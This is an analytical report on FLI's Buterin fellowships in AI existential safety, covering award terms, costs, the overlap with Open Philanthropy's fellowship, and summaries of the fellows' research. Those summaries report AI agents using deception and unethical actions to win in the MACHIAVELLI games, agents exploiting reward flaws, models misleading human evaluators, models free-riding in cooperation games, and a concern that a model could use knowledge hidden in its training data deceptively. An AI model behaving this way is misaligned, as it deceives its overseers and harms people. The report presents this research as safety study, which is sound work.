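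The confirmation is also rather easy to give, and because the student costs them so little, some professors will agree without knowing or caring much about the subject. FLI asked advisors to support the research but didn't require expertise in it. A stricter rule would have limited fellows to the few departments with experts, but under this one a fellow may have to learn much of the subject from people elsewhere.

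### The postdoc's mentor

PhD students could apply to FLI before they had an advisor, but postdocs had to find a mentor first. According to a Harvard University funding notice, the mentor, typically a professor at the host university, had to commit in writing to supporting the applicant's AI existential safety research if FLI awarded the fellowship. This included making sure the fellow had office space and was welcomed by the local research community.

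Office space matters because a postdoc who arrives with outside money isn't part of anyone's existing project, and a crowded department may have little reason to find them a desk. Without one, the postdoc misses many of the seminars and casual conversations that are the point of being at a university.

The host university may have its own paperwork and an earlier deadline. University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* told applicants to fill in a request form to be assigned a research administrator, who would handle the application with them. Albany's internal deadline was 19 December 2025, seventeen days before FLI's.

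### What the awards were worth

The table gives the terms of the last call. The research fund was for expenses such as travel and computing.

| | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years, extension possible | Up to 3 years, subject to annual renewal |
| Tuition and fees | Covered | None |
| Annual stipend in the US, UK and Canada | Up to $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Annual stipend elsewhere | Adjusted to local conditions | Adjusted to local conditions |
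| Research fund | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

At the full rate, the stipend totals $200,000 over five years for a PhD student and $240,000 over three years for a postdoc. If FLI paid the research fund only once, the stipend and fund together would come to $210,000 and $250,000. If it paid the fund every year, the totals would be $250,000 and $270,000.

The $10,000 fund was probably annual. The Center for Human-Compatible AI described it in 2021 as $10,000 a year for both awards. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, "annual funding" would cover a PhD student's tuition, fees and stipend "as well as a fund of $10,000", which most naturally means $10,000 every year. The evidence is weaker for postdocs. The Future of Life Institute usually offered them "an annual $80,000 stipend and a fund of up to $10,000", where "annual" may apply only to the stipend.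 The institute's own pages for the last call list a $10,000 fund without a time period. For a PhD student who has to rent computers for experiments, the difference between $10,000 and $50,000 over the whole degree could matter a lot.

None of these totals includes PhD tuition. The early calls were ambiguous about this, because "tuition, fees, and the stipend of the student's PhD program up to $40,000" could mean that the $40,000 limit applied to all three combined. CoinDesk reported the original terms similarly, as up to $40,000 a year for tuition and a stipend. FLI's page for the last call clearly lists tuition and fees separately from the $40,000 stipend.

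FLI may have had this problem in mind on 4 October 2021, when it changed the stipend terms along with the eligibility rules. The revised terms also included the adjustment for other countries, which is not in either September account. The adjustment could presumably raise the stipend as well as lower it. One fellow in the class of 2022 went to Zurich, one of the most expensive cities in the world, where $40,000 would buy relatively little.

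"Up to" probably also meant that FLI would match the stipend the student's programme set, so a student whose programme paid $34,000 would get $34,000.

FLI offered the same stipends in 2025 as in 2021. American consumer prices rose by about 18% over those four years, so the $40,000 PhD stipend would have had to rise to roughly $47,000 to keep its value. If a university's standard stipend has risen above $40,000, the advisor or department now has to pay the difference.

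FLI's accounts don't show how much it committed to the fellows, but these terms allow a rough estimate. FLI lists 17 PhD fellows and four postdocs in the classes of 2022 to 2026. If all of them received the full stipend and an annual research fund for the whole term, the cost would be $5.33 million. Adding an illustrative $30,000 a year in tuition for every PhD fellow would bring the total to $7.88 million.

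Either sum is less than a third of the $25 million that FLI announced in 2021. Extensions, events and expensive universities would raise the actual total, while fellows who finished early would lower it. But tuition would have to average more than $230,000 a year for these 21 people to use up the $25 million, so most of that money must have gone to other things or remained unspent.

### Keeping the fellowship

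PhD fellows had to send FLI a progress report of about one page every summer, by 1 July in earlier calls, to show that they were still eligible. They could lose the funding if they left the PhD programme, stopped researching AI existential safety, no longer had an advisor who supported that research, or failed to send the report.

Postdocs had less security than PhD fellows, whose funding continued as long as they remained eligible. FLI renewed postdocs' funding each year only if their progress reports were "satisfactory", according to Research Connect's notice about the last call, and the published terms don't define the word. A postdoc who found after ten months that a method didn't work might have learned something valuable, but couldn't be sure that FLI would pay for another year. PhD fellows could therefore try riskier research.

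One page a year doesn't let FLI supervise fellows very closely. FLI might not notice if a PhD fellow drifted away from the project she had proposed, and she would need a new advisor confirmation only if she changed advisors.

FLI also expected fellows to take part in annual workshops. By the last call, they had to pledge to donate half their pay if they took a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship.

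## How the fellowships differed from earlier awards for machine-learning talent

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the doctorates of students concerned about AI's long-term effects before FLI did. It started the Open Phil AI Fellowship in 2018 and chose five classes of PhD students, the last in 2022. Fellows were offered almost exactly the same money as FLI offered later, but they could choose what to study, while FLI would pay only for AI existential safety research.

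### A broad mandate

According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's page about the class of 2021, the programme looked for applicants who were academically excellent, knew the technical side of the subject, reasoned carefully and wanted to put AI's biggest long-run effects on the world at the centre of their work. They didn't have to think AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy expected AI to be good for people on the whole. It also thought AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and that this carried significant risks.

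The Open Phil AI Fellowship didn't require research on safety. UCSB GradPost's 2020 notice, *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications*, described it as open to people interested in "any research topic within AI". Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, discuss it with each other and act on their conclusions.

The table gives the size of each class and Open Philanthropy's estimate of its cost over five years.

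| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The averages differ partly because fellows joined at different stages of the PhD and tuition varies a great deal between universities. Under the 2020 terms, funding lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student who won the fellowship in her third year cost less than one just starting. The 2022 average is probably also low because FLI paid half the cost of five of that year's eleven fellows.

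Competition for Open Philanthropy's fellowship grew quickly. It chose its first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. By 2020 it had more than 380 applicants for ten awards, and in 2021 it chose four fellows from 397, or about one in 99. FLI chose about one in eleven applicants in its first call. Most machine-learning students have no plan for research on existential risk, so many of the people who could apply to Open Philanthropy had no reason to apply to FLI, and the difference in acceptance rates doesn't mean that FLI's fellows were weaker.

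The number of fellows in 2021 is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's page gives the number as four but profiles five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists five fellows and a cost of $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is roughly what one student might cost over five years. Perhaps one of the five declined the money, and Open Philanthropy corrected the totals but left the profile up. With five fellows, about one in 79 applicants would have been successful.

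Some of these fellows would have had trouble getting money from FLI for the work in their profiles. Noam Brown, in the class of 2018, had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Poker is a game with hidden information, and work on agents for such games doesn't automatically qualify for FLI funding. Jared Quincy Davis, in the class of 2021, wanted to apply advances like those behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo to many more real-world problems, partly because this could speed up technological progress. Meena Jagadeesan, in the same class, worked partly on fairness, and FLI would have wanted a plan connecting that work to existential risk.

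Others in the class of 2021 were much closer to FLI's definition. Tan Zhi-Xuan was studying how to infer people's goals and values, and Collin Burns hoped to use language to interpret and control models. The profiles were short, and any of these people might have been able to write a proposal that FLI would accept, but Open Philanthropy's fellowship didn't require them to.

### The terms side by side

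The table compares the PhD awards, using Open Philanthropy's calls for 2020 and 2021 and FLI's terms as they stood by 2025. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had no equivalent for postdocs.

| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Buterin PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| What the student must study | Any topic in AI, with an interest in its long-term effects | AI existential safety |
| What the advisor must confirm | Nothing stated in the 2021 call | Support for the student's AI existential safety research |
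| Academic stage | Current and incoming PhD students, including those with other funding | Incoming PhD students, and current ones without other funding for this research |
| Countries | Any | Any |
| Money | Tuition, fees, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year | Tuition, fees, up to $40,000 stipend (adjusted outside the US, UK and Canada) and a $10,000 research fund |
| Length | Up to 5 years, renewal possible | 5 years, extension possible |
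| Community | Gatherings planned once or twice a year | Annual workshops and other events |
| Later employment | No restriction stated in the 2021 call | Half of pay to charity after joining certain AI companies within two years |

The two awards had the same deadline in 2021. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Bergal (2021) asked for applications by 29 October, the day FLI's first PhD call closed. A student who wanted to work on AI safety could apply for both.

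Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding if its fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. Such a student would mainly gain more freedom to choose her research and people to discuss it with. FLI's rule for current students made its money more likely to change what they worked on, though the rule didn't apply to new students.

Advisors had to confirm different things because the awards covered different subjects. A professor can tell FLI that she will support a thesis on detecting deception in language models, but it is much harder to promise support for whatever a student may decide is most valuable in three years. Under the broad mandate, the funder left fellows free to choose their topics, but a fellow who wanted to change topic still had to persuade the professor, who might have other plans for the group.

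FLI's employment pledge came later, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 call contains nothing similar. Chris Maddison, a member of the class of 2018, was a research scientist at DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, while he was a doctoral student at Oxford. FLI now lists Google DeepMind among the companies its pledge covers. Open Philanthropy evidently thought someone could work for such a company and still think well about AI's long-term effects.

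### What each funder was betting on

Open Philanthropy wrote that its basic aim was "to enable excellent researchers to think through for themselves" which work was likely to be valuable. It published a list of alignment topics but encouraged applicants to propose others, and it expected fellows to develop many promising directions that it hadn't thought of.

The list had three broad categories: reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Reward learning research tries to get AI systems to learn goals that are too complicated to write down. Open Philanthropy's example of the danger was a very capable system that was told to maximise the money in a bank account and might commit crimes to do so. Reliability research tries to make systems behave as intended in situations that differ from their training, including ones that an opponent has designed to make them fail. All three categories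 overlap with FLI's definition, so the two funders largely agreed on which problems looked promising but disagreed about whether to require fellows to work on them.

The case for letting fellows choose what to work on is strongest when a field is young. A funder that lists the important problems will probably miss some, and a good researcher who spends five years on the subject should come to understand it better than the funder did at the start. A broad programme can also attract a talented student who is curious about AI's future but hasn't yet decided that safety is the best thing to work on, whereas FLI's fellowships are only for students who have.

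But fellows who are free to choose their research still have to think about their careers. They need publications, and other researchers may be more interested in a model that performs better than in an argument that it might be dangerous. A fellow might sincerely conclude that the research she already planned to do is the most valuable.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) justified funding only work on a stated problem by arguing that the problem was neglected. Efforts to reduce existential risks, as Gilgallon put it, "receive remarkably little funding and attention relative to their importance". If so, general funding for talented AI researchers will mostly support other work, and a funder that wants more work on the neglected problem should ask for it directly. FLI later described its aim as "a vibrant AI existential safety research community", which also requires enough people working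 on the same subject.

This approach depends much more on the funder defining the problem well. If the most useful research falls outside FLI's definition, its fellows can't move to it without risking their funding. FLI reduced this risk by letting applicants challenge existing lists of problems, but their research must still be about existential safety.

A simple calculation shows what the broad approach would have to achieve. Suppose that two programmes have the same number of fellows. In the broad one, a share q of them end up working on the problem that the funder cares about, and each of these does r times as much useful work on it as a fellow in the narrow one. The broad programme produces more useful work if

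q × r > 1

If half of the broad programme's fellows choose the problem, they have to be more than twice as productive as the narrow programme's fellows, but if four-fifths do, they only have to be just over 25% more productive. The calculation favours FLI because it counts all other research as worthless. Open Philanthropy would have rejected that assumption because it hoped fellows would find valuable problems that weren't on anyone's list. The values of q and r are also guesses, so the calculation can't show which programme was better.

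In 2018 Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified" people early in their careers. This was closer than its broad approach to what FLI did three years later, though on a very small scale.

Companies also paid for PhDs in machine learning. Google, Facebook and Nvidia all had fellowships in these years, and students didn't need an interest in existential risk to win them. OpenAI's later Superalignment Fellowship, announced in December 2023, was closer in subject to FLI's because it was for graduate students working on alignment. It offered $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The stipend was nearly twice FLI's, and the research money was seven and a half times FLI's $10,000 fund. OpenAI also planned to pay the computing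 money directly to students where it could, so that their universities couldn't decide how to spend it.

That would be very attractive to someone who needs to train large models. But one year is a short time in a PhD, and OpenAI only hoped to continue the programme. A student with five years of FLI funding could plan a whole thesis. She would also have no financial reason to avoid criticising the company whose models she was studying, which matters to FLI because it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest".

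### The five fellows who held both awards

Five students in Open Philanthropy's class of 2022 also held Buterin Fellowships: Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy said that it and FLI had split the students' funding equally.

Open Philanthropy's page mistakenly calls the five Vitalik Buterin "Postdoctoral" Fellows. All five are on FLI's list of PhD fellows for 2022, and Open Philanthropy's profiles describe them as current or incoming PhD students. In *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) named Nisan Stiennon as FLI's only postdoctoral fellow that year and reported that a panel of 25 academics from outside FLI had chosen the fellows.

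Five of FLI's eight PhD fellows also won Open Philanthropy's award, which had a much broader remit. This is far more than one would expect by chance. If all eight had applied and Open Philanthropy had drawn its eleven winners at random from 397 applicants, the number it had the year before, it would have picked 0.2 FLI fellows on average. Strong students who want to work on existential safety can evidently satisfy both funders, because FLI funds the research they would choose freely.

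The overlap is weaker evidence that both funders were good at judging talent. AI safety was a small field in 2022, and the same few research groups had trained or advised several of the candidates. Chen and Jenner had both worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Anwar's advisor at Cambridge was David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES*. A letter from a well-known researcher could have impressed both funders' reviewers. The funders must also have talked to each other to divide the costs, and they may have discussed the candidates before choosing.

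FLI's rule about current students may explain why some students won only Open Philanthropy's award. Three of the eleven students in Open Philanthropy's class of 2022 had not yet started their PhDs, and all three also became Buterin Fellows. Only two of the eight who had already started, Anwar and Jin, became Buterin Fellows. The numbers are small, but this is what one would expect if FLI turned away current students who had other funding, or if such students didn't apply.

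Their research topics explain less about why they were not on FLI's list. Daniel Kunin, who was using ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn, might have struggled to meet FLI's definition. But Lauro Langosco, whom Krueger also advised, gave alignment as his main interest and would have had little trouble meeting it. He must have been absent from the list for another reason, perhaps because he did not apply.

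Splitting the cost meant each funder could support more people, but it also suggests that FLI added less than one would assume from its list of fellows. Open Philanthropy had chosen these five students itself and would presumably have paid for them in full without FLI. FLI's half therefore saved Open Philanthropy money to spend on other people, but probably didn't bring these five into the field. Open Philanthropy's half likewise saved FLI money and probably didn't bring them in either.

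The split also lowers the estimate of what FLI committed to its fellows. Halving the cost of five PhD fellows reduces the estimate before tuition by $625,000, from $5.33 million to about $4.7 million. With the same allowance for tuition, the total falls from $7.88 million to $6.88 million.

### After 2022

The class of 2022 was the last on Open Philanthropy's list, and the organisation doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it chose no more. The programme may have become less necessary once another funder was willing to support many of the same students, but that is only a guess. Existing fellows kept their funding. Open Philanthropy had planned the 2022 awards over five years, and one fellow, Cassidy Laidlaw, had deferred his until 2023.

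Open Philanthropy continued to support individuals through other programmes, including the Century Fellowship, which took applications until September 2023. That fellowship offered help with starting new organisations, which is of little use to a PhD student who needs a stipend.

In autumn 2022 Chen and Jin, who held both awards, wrote that they "strongly recommend" FLI's fellowship to anyone it suited. FLI chose new PhD fellows in each of the next three years, while Open Philanthropy's programme admitted no new classes.

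## The class of 2022 and its research

FLI announced its first fellows in July 2022. With eight PhD fellows and one postdoc, the class of 2022 is still the largest. At least one of them had known for some time, since the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* (2022), a short notice of Zhijing Jin's award, has the date 4 May. The table gives the PhD fellows' institutions and research plans as Jones described them in FLI's newsletter. (Will Jones, who wrote the newsletter, is not the fellow Erik Jones.)

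| Fellow | Institution in 2022 | Planned research |
|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | University of Cambridge | Learning constraints from behaviour, limiting side effects, coping with new conditions |
| Stephen Casper | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Interpretable and robust AI |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Aligning even very powerful AI with human values |
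| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute, Germany | Language processing for social good, and causality |
| Erik Jones | UC Berkeley | Robustness of future machine-learning systems |
| Alexander Pan | UC Berkeley | Alignment, robustness to attack, detecting anomalies |
| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Robustness of objectives, and learned optimisation |

Four of the eight fellows were at UC Berkeley. Chen's subject, reinforcement learning, means training a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Several fellows soon moved away from their plans. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the work below is about language models, though only Jin's plan clearly involved them.

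### Training on human approval

Casper, Chen and Anwar helped write *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). The paper surveys this method, known as RLHF, which in 2023 was a central part of how companies trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The survey examined which of the method's faults better practice could fix and which would remain however carefully a company applied it.

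The 32 authors reviewed published results and ran no new experiments. They described 23 problems with RLHF and classified 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. A fundamental problem is one that developers could overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | 6 | 4 | People judge difficult work badly |
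| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 | One score can't represent people who disagree |
| Training the final model | 4 | 2 | The model pursues a wrong goal in new situations, even if every reward in training was right |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 | None |

One fundamental problem comes from the usual way of collecting feedback, which is to show people two answers and ask which is better. This records which answer won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues gave an example in which answers of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. The evaluator recognises an answer of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. The average value the evaluator gives to B is

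0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

or four times the value of A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons. A typical reward model gives the two types scores a and b, and predicts that A will win with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

To match the 60%, a has to exceed b by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers would then train the language model to produce A, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Numerical ratings would capture how much better B is when it wins, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently.

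The survey separates tractable problems from fundamental ones, and two earlier experiments it cites illustrate the difference. In one, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object because the evaluators couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues classed such failures as tractable, presumably because evaluators could be given a better view. In the other, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues classed this problem as fundamental because it should get worse as models exceed human ability.

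They admitted that the distinction is not sharp. Evaluators could use another AI system to help them find errors, for example, which the survey recommends studying. If that still counts as RLHF, poor human judgement looks like a less fundamental problem, although people then need some reason to trust the system helping them. The survey's main advice was to combine RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways, and to make companies disclose how they choose evaluators and test their reward models.

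The survey fits the analysis branch of FLI's definition fairly well. It sets out technical problems, and the fundamental ones include models that mislead their evaluators and agents that seek power. But it also discusses political bias in chatbots and the pay of workers in Kenya. Most of its argument would interest readers who don't worry about human extinction.

### Measuring the pursuit of power

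In 2023 Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, to measure how far AI agents seek power and otherwise behave badly in pursuit of their goals. An agent reads a scene, chooses from a menu of actions and receives a reward when it achieves one of the game's goals.

Each action also has labels for the harm it does. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the benchmark, these cover power-seeking, thirteen kinds of ethical violation, and disutility, meaning losses of well-being. The measure of power covers physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. Researchers can use the labels to compare an agent's performance in the game with the harm it does.

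*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems have misled people, reports that Pan and colleagues found that agents often used deception and other unethical behaviour to reach their goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and behaved least ethically. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethics.

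An agent trained only to win will, unsurprisingly, lie when lying helps it win. The result for GPT-4 is more informative, because nobody built it to win adventure games. But people write these games to be exciting, which gives them a reason to reward crime. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from the stories, and an agent that steals in a story won't necessarily steal when it has access to a real bank account.

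MACHIAVELLI is one of the clearest matches for FLI's definition among the fellows' work because it is a benchmark for deception and the pursuit of resources. Other researchers were still using its games two years later in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, which tests a way to steer an agent's choices during use instead of retraining it. The paper covers only ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and the ten most common kinds of violation, so it does not show how well the method handles rarer violations.

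### Look-ahead in a chess network

Benchmarks measure what an AI system does, but an overseer may also want to know how it makes decisions. A system that works out the consequences of its future actions could be much more capable in unfamiliar situations than one that relies on rules of thumb. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of planning in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine.

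Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program that explores possible future moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the network, which takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network has 15 layers, or stages of calculation. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could investigate which squares held the information used in a decision.

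They began with 900,000 puzzles. They threw out those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might not require planning, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the checkmate, so a network that looks ahead should have some record of h4 when it chooses g6.

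To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If Leela became much less likely to choose the right move, the original numbers for that square must have held information Leela needed.

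They measured the effect in log odds. A move with probability p has log odds of

ln(p / (1 − p))

Replacing the numbers in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out that square, the square where the first move would land and the square they had altered. This effect averaged only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

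The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When the researchers set this one connection out of about 1.5 million to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

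Other heads follow how a particular piece moves, so a rook head connects squares along ranks and files. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that move's square through the heads for the piece that would be there. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

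Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. It identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random settings did so only 15% of the time, so the first probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the puzzles were unusually hard and Leela had solved all of them. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because one player sacrificed a piece and the other took it. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play at a time, and couldn't say whether Leela compares alternatives.

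Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves, though how it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, or tendencies acquired in training, can override look-ahead in a chess network, so finding that a system plans is not enough to predict what it will do.

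Chess engines don't pose an existential risk, so the study meets FLI's definition only if it helps people analyse more dangerous systems. Jenner and colleagues made a modest case that it does. They presented the study as proof that a network can learn complicated planning without being trained to do so, and suggested using Leela to study learned optimisation on a small scale. Learned optimisation occurs when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and the worry is that this objective may not be the one its developers intended. This seems a reasonable way to generalise the work, though they said the result doesn't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

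### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Treutlein was a lead author of *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which tests whether a language model can combine hints from separate training documents into a fact that no single document contains. Developers might try to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen, by deleting it from the training data, but hints about it would remain in other documents.

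In the simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on new material. The material gave distances between well-known cities and five others identified only by codes such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only well-known cities at least 2,000 km from each coded city and added errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't simply match them to figures it already knew.

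They then asked questions that didn't appear in the new material, such as which city this was and what people ate there. The prompts contained no distances, and the model could not write out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned copies, each trained on 25,225 examples, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When choosing between the local food and dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

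Another task involved coins. The researchers trained models on the results of individual flips and then asked how likely a coin was to land heads. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the coin's true chance of heads. With 122 flips this is about 0.04 for either coin, so a cutoff near 75% is roughly 1.3 standard deviations from both averages, which gives the right answer about nine times in ten. The models were often wrong when asked directly, but the probabilities they gave to the two options were revealing. From these, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

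Models could also work out simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. After training on thousands of separate examples, GPT-3.5 could often write a definition such as "x + 14" and work backward from an output to its input. It was much worse at combining two functions, where it beat the baseline by only 6%. In the hardest version, each model trained on a mixture of two unnamed functions and then had to pick the correct pair from a list. The models did poorly, though better than chance.

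The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. It did worse on every task than it had after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had inferred the hidden facts during training rather than when asked. But the researchers had chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning from training and hadn't tried to improve the prompts, so this isn't a fair general comparison of the two methods.

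GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to succeed in dangerous cases, which would require far more complicated inferences from much messier data. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures in 2024 are weak evidence that current models would also fail.

The work plausibly fits FLI's definition. Overseers who read all the training data might still not know what a model had learned from it, and a deceptive model could use that knowledge without writing it down. The experiments show that deleting a fact is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, though they don't show any model using such knowledge to deceive.

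### Research agendas and groups of models

By 2024 the fellows had studied training methods, bad behaviour, internal planning and hidden knowledge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) combined problems of all these kinds into one agenda. Half of the PhD fellows (Casper, Jenner and Pan) were among its more than 40 authors. It describes 18 challenges, of which seven concern understanding language models, six concern building and releasing them, and five concern their place in society. It also poses more than 200 research questions.

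Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for people new to the field and meant each question to be about the size of a doctoral thesis. One of their 18 challenges was that fine-tuning fails to ensure safety, so the problems in the RLHF survey were evidently still open a year later. They also asked whether someone could poison a model by planting scattered evidence of the kind studied in *Connecting the Dots*.

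The agenda by Anwar and colleagues closely matches FLI's example of setting out technical problems and arguing for their importance, and a later applicant could use it to justify a proposal. But it prioritized non-speculative challenges relevant to current and forthcoming models, and arguments about human extinction are bound to be somewhat speculative. Its sections on agents with their own goals are well within FLI's subject, but those on education and inequality are far from it.

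One of the 18 challenges is that a group of AI systems may be unsafe even if each system is safe by itself. Jin's group has worked on this problem. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied whether sustainable cooperation emerges in a society of language-model agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, behave in public goods games.

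In the standard public goods game, each of n players can pay money into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by m, which is more than 1 but less than n, and divides it equally among everyone. A player who pays in 1 therefore gets back

m / n

which is less than 1. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the person who made it but 2 to the group. Everyone does well if everyone pays, but each player does better still by paying nothing and sharing what the others put in. Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders of this sort. If the same happens outside games, making models better at reasoning won't necessarily make groups of them easier to live with.

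FLI's definition doesn't mention groups of AI systems, but the work could still qualify through Critch's argument about the harm that many interacting systems might do. Some of the group's other recent papers are harder to reconcile with the definition, because they deal with political bias, human rights and content moderation, where the obvious harms fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Jin may have a coherent plan connecting these papers to existential risk, as FLI requires, but it isn't clear from their titles.

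### Crediting papers to the fellowship

The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results on its page for the PhD fellowships, but the list is a poor guide to what the fellows produced with FLI's support. Eleven of the papers come from Jin's lab, and none is by any of the four Berkeley fellows. The list leaves out two papers that credit FLI. Jenner and colleagues thanked FLI, Open Philanthropy and a Schmidt Futures programme for funding the chess study, and *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges Treutlein's FLI fellowship. The list does include the RLHF survey, whose acknowledgements don't mention FLI.

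FLI may have helped pay for a paper even if the paper doesn't acknowledge it. A stipend pays for a student's time, whatever she is writing, and researchers often thank only those who helped with a particular paper. Papers that do acknowledge FLI's funding might still have been written without it.

Dates can sometimes show that the fellowship didn't fund a paper. FLI lists *When to Make Exceptions*, which Jin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. Submissions closed in mid-May, about two weeks after the Max Planck Institute announced the award, so the team must have done most of the research beforehand. FLI also lists a 2023 survey co-written by Yawen Duan, a member of the class of 2026. The fellowship can't have paid for that survey unless Duan had earlier support from FLI.

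Even where the dates fit, FLI was rarely the only funder. It split the cost of five of the eight fellows equally with Open Philanthropy. Treutlein also worked on *Connecting the Dots* during an Astra Fellowship, a separate research programme. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided computing for the project, and OpenAI provided free credits and the access to GPT-4 fine-tuning that the GPT-4 results required.

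A crude way to share the credit for the RLHF survey would be to divide it equally among the 32 authors and give FLI half of Chen's and Anwar's shares and all of Casper's. FLI would then get

(1 + ½ + ½) / 32

or about 6%. This probably understates its part, because Casper was one of the two main writers and organisers, and the survey might not exist without him. But if Casper would have done the same work on another grant, FLI's true contribution was close to zero.

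Several of the fellows were already in the field and may well have continued without the fellowship. Casper had published a paper in 2020 on the weaknesses that a superintelligent AI might have. Pan had shown by early 2022 that more capable agents are more likely to exploit flaws in their rewards, a result that the RLHF survey cites. Chen and Jenner had worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to Open Philanthropy, Treutlein was studying learned optimisation before starting at Berkeley, and Anwar was already working on human-aligned AI as a doctoral student at Cambridge. FLI sensibly chose people with a record of caring about the subject, but such people are also the most likely to have carried on without its support.

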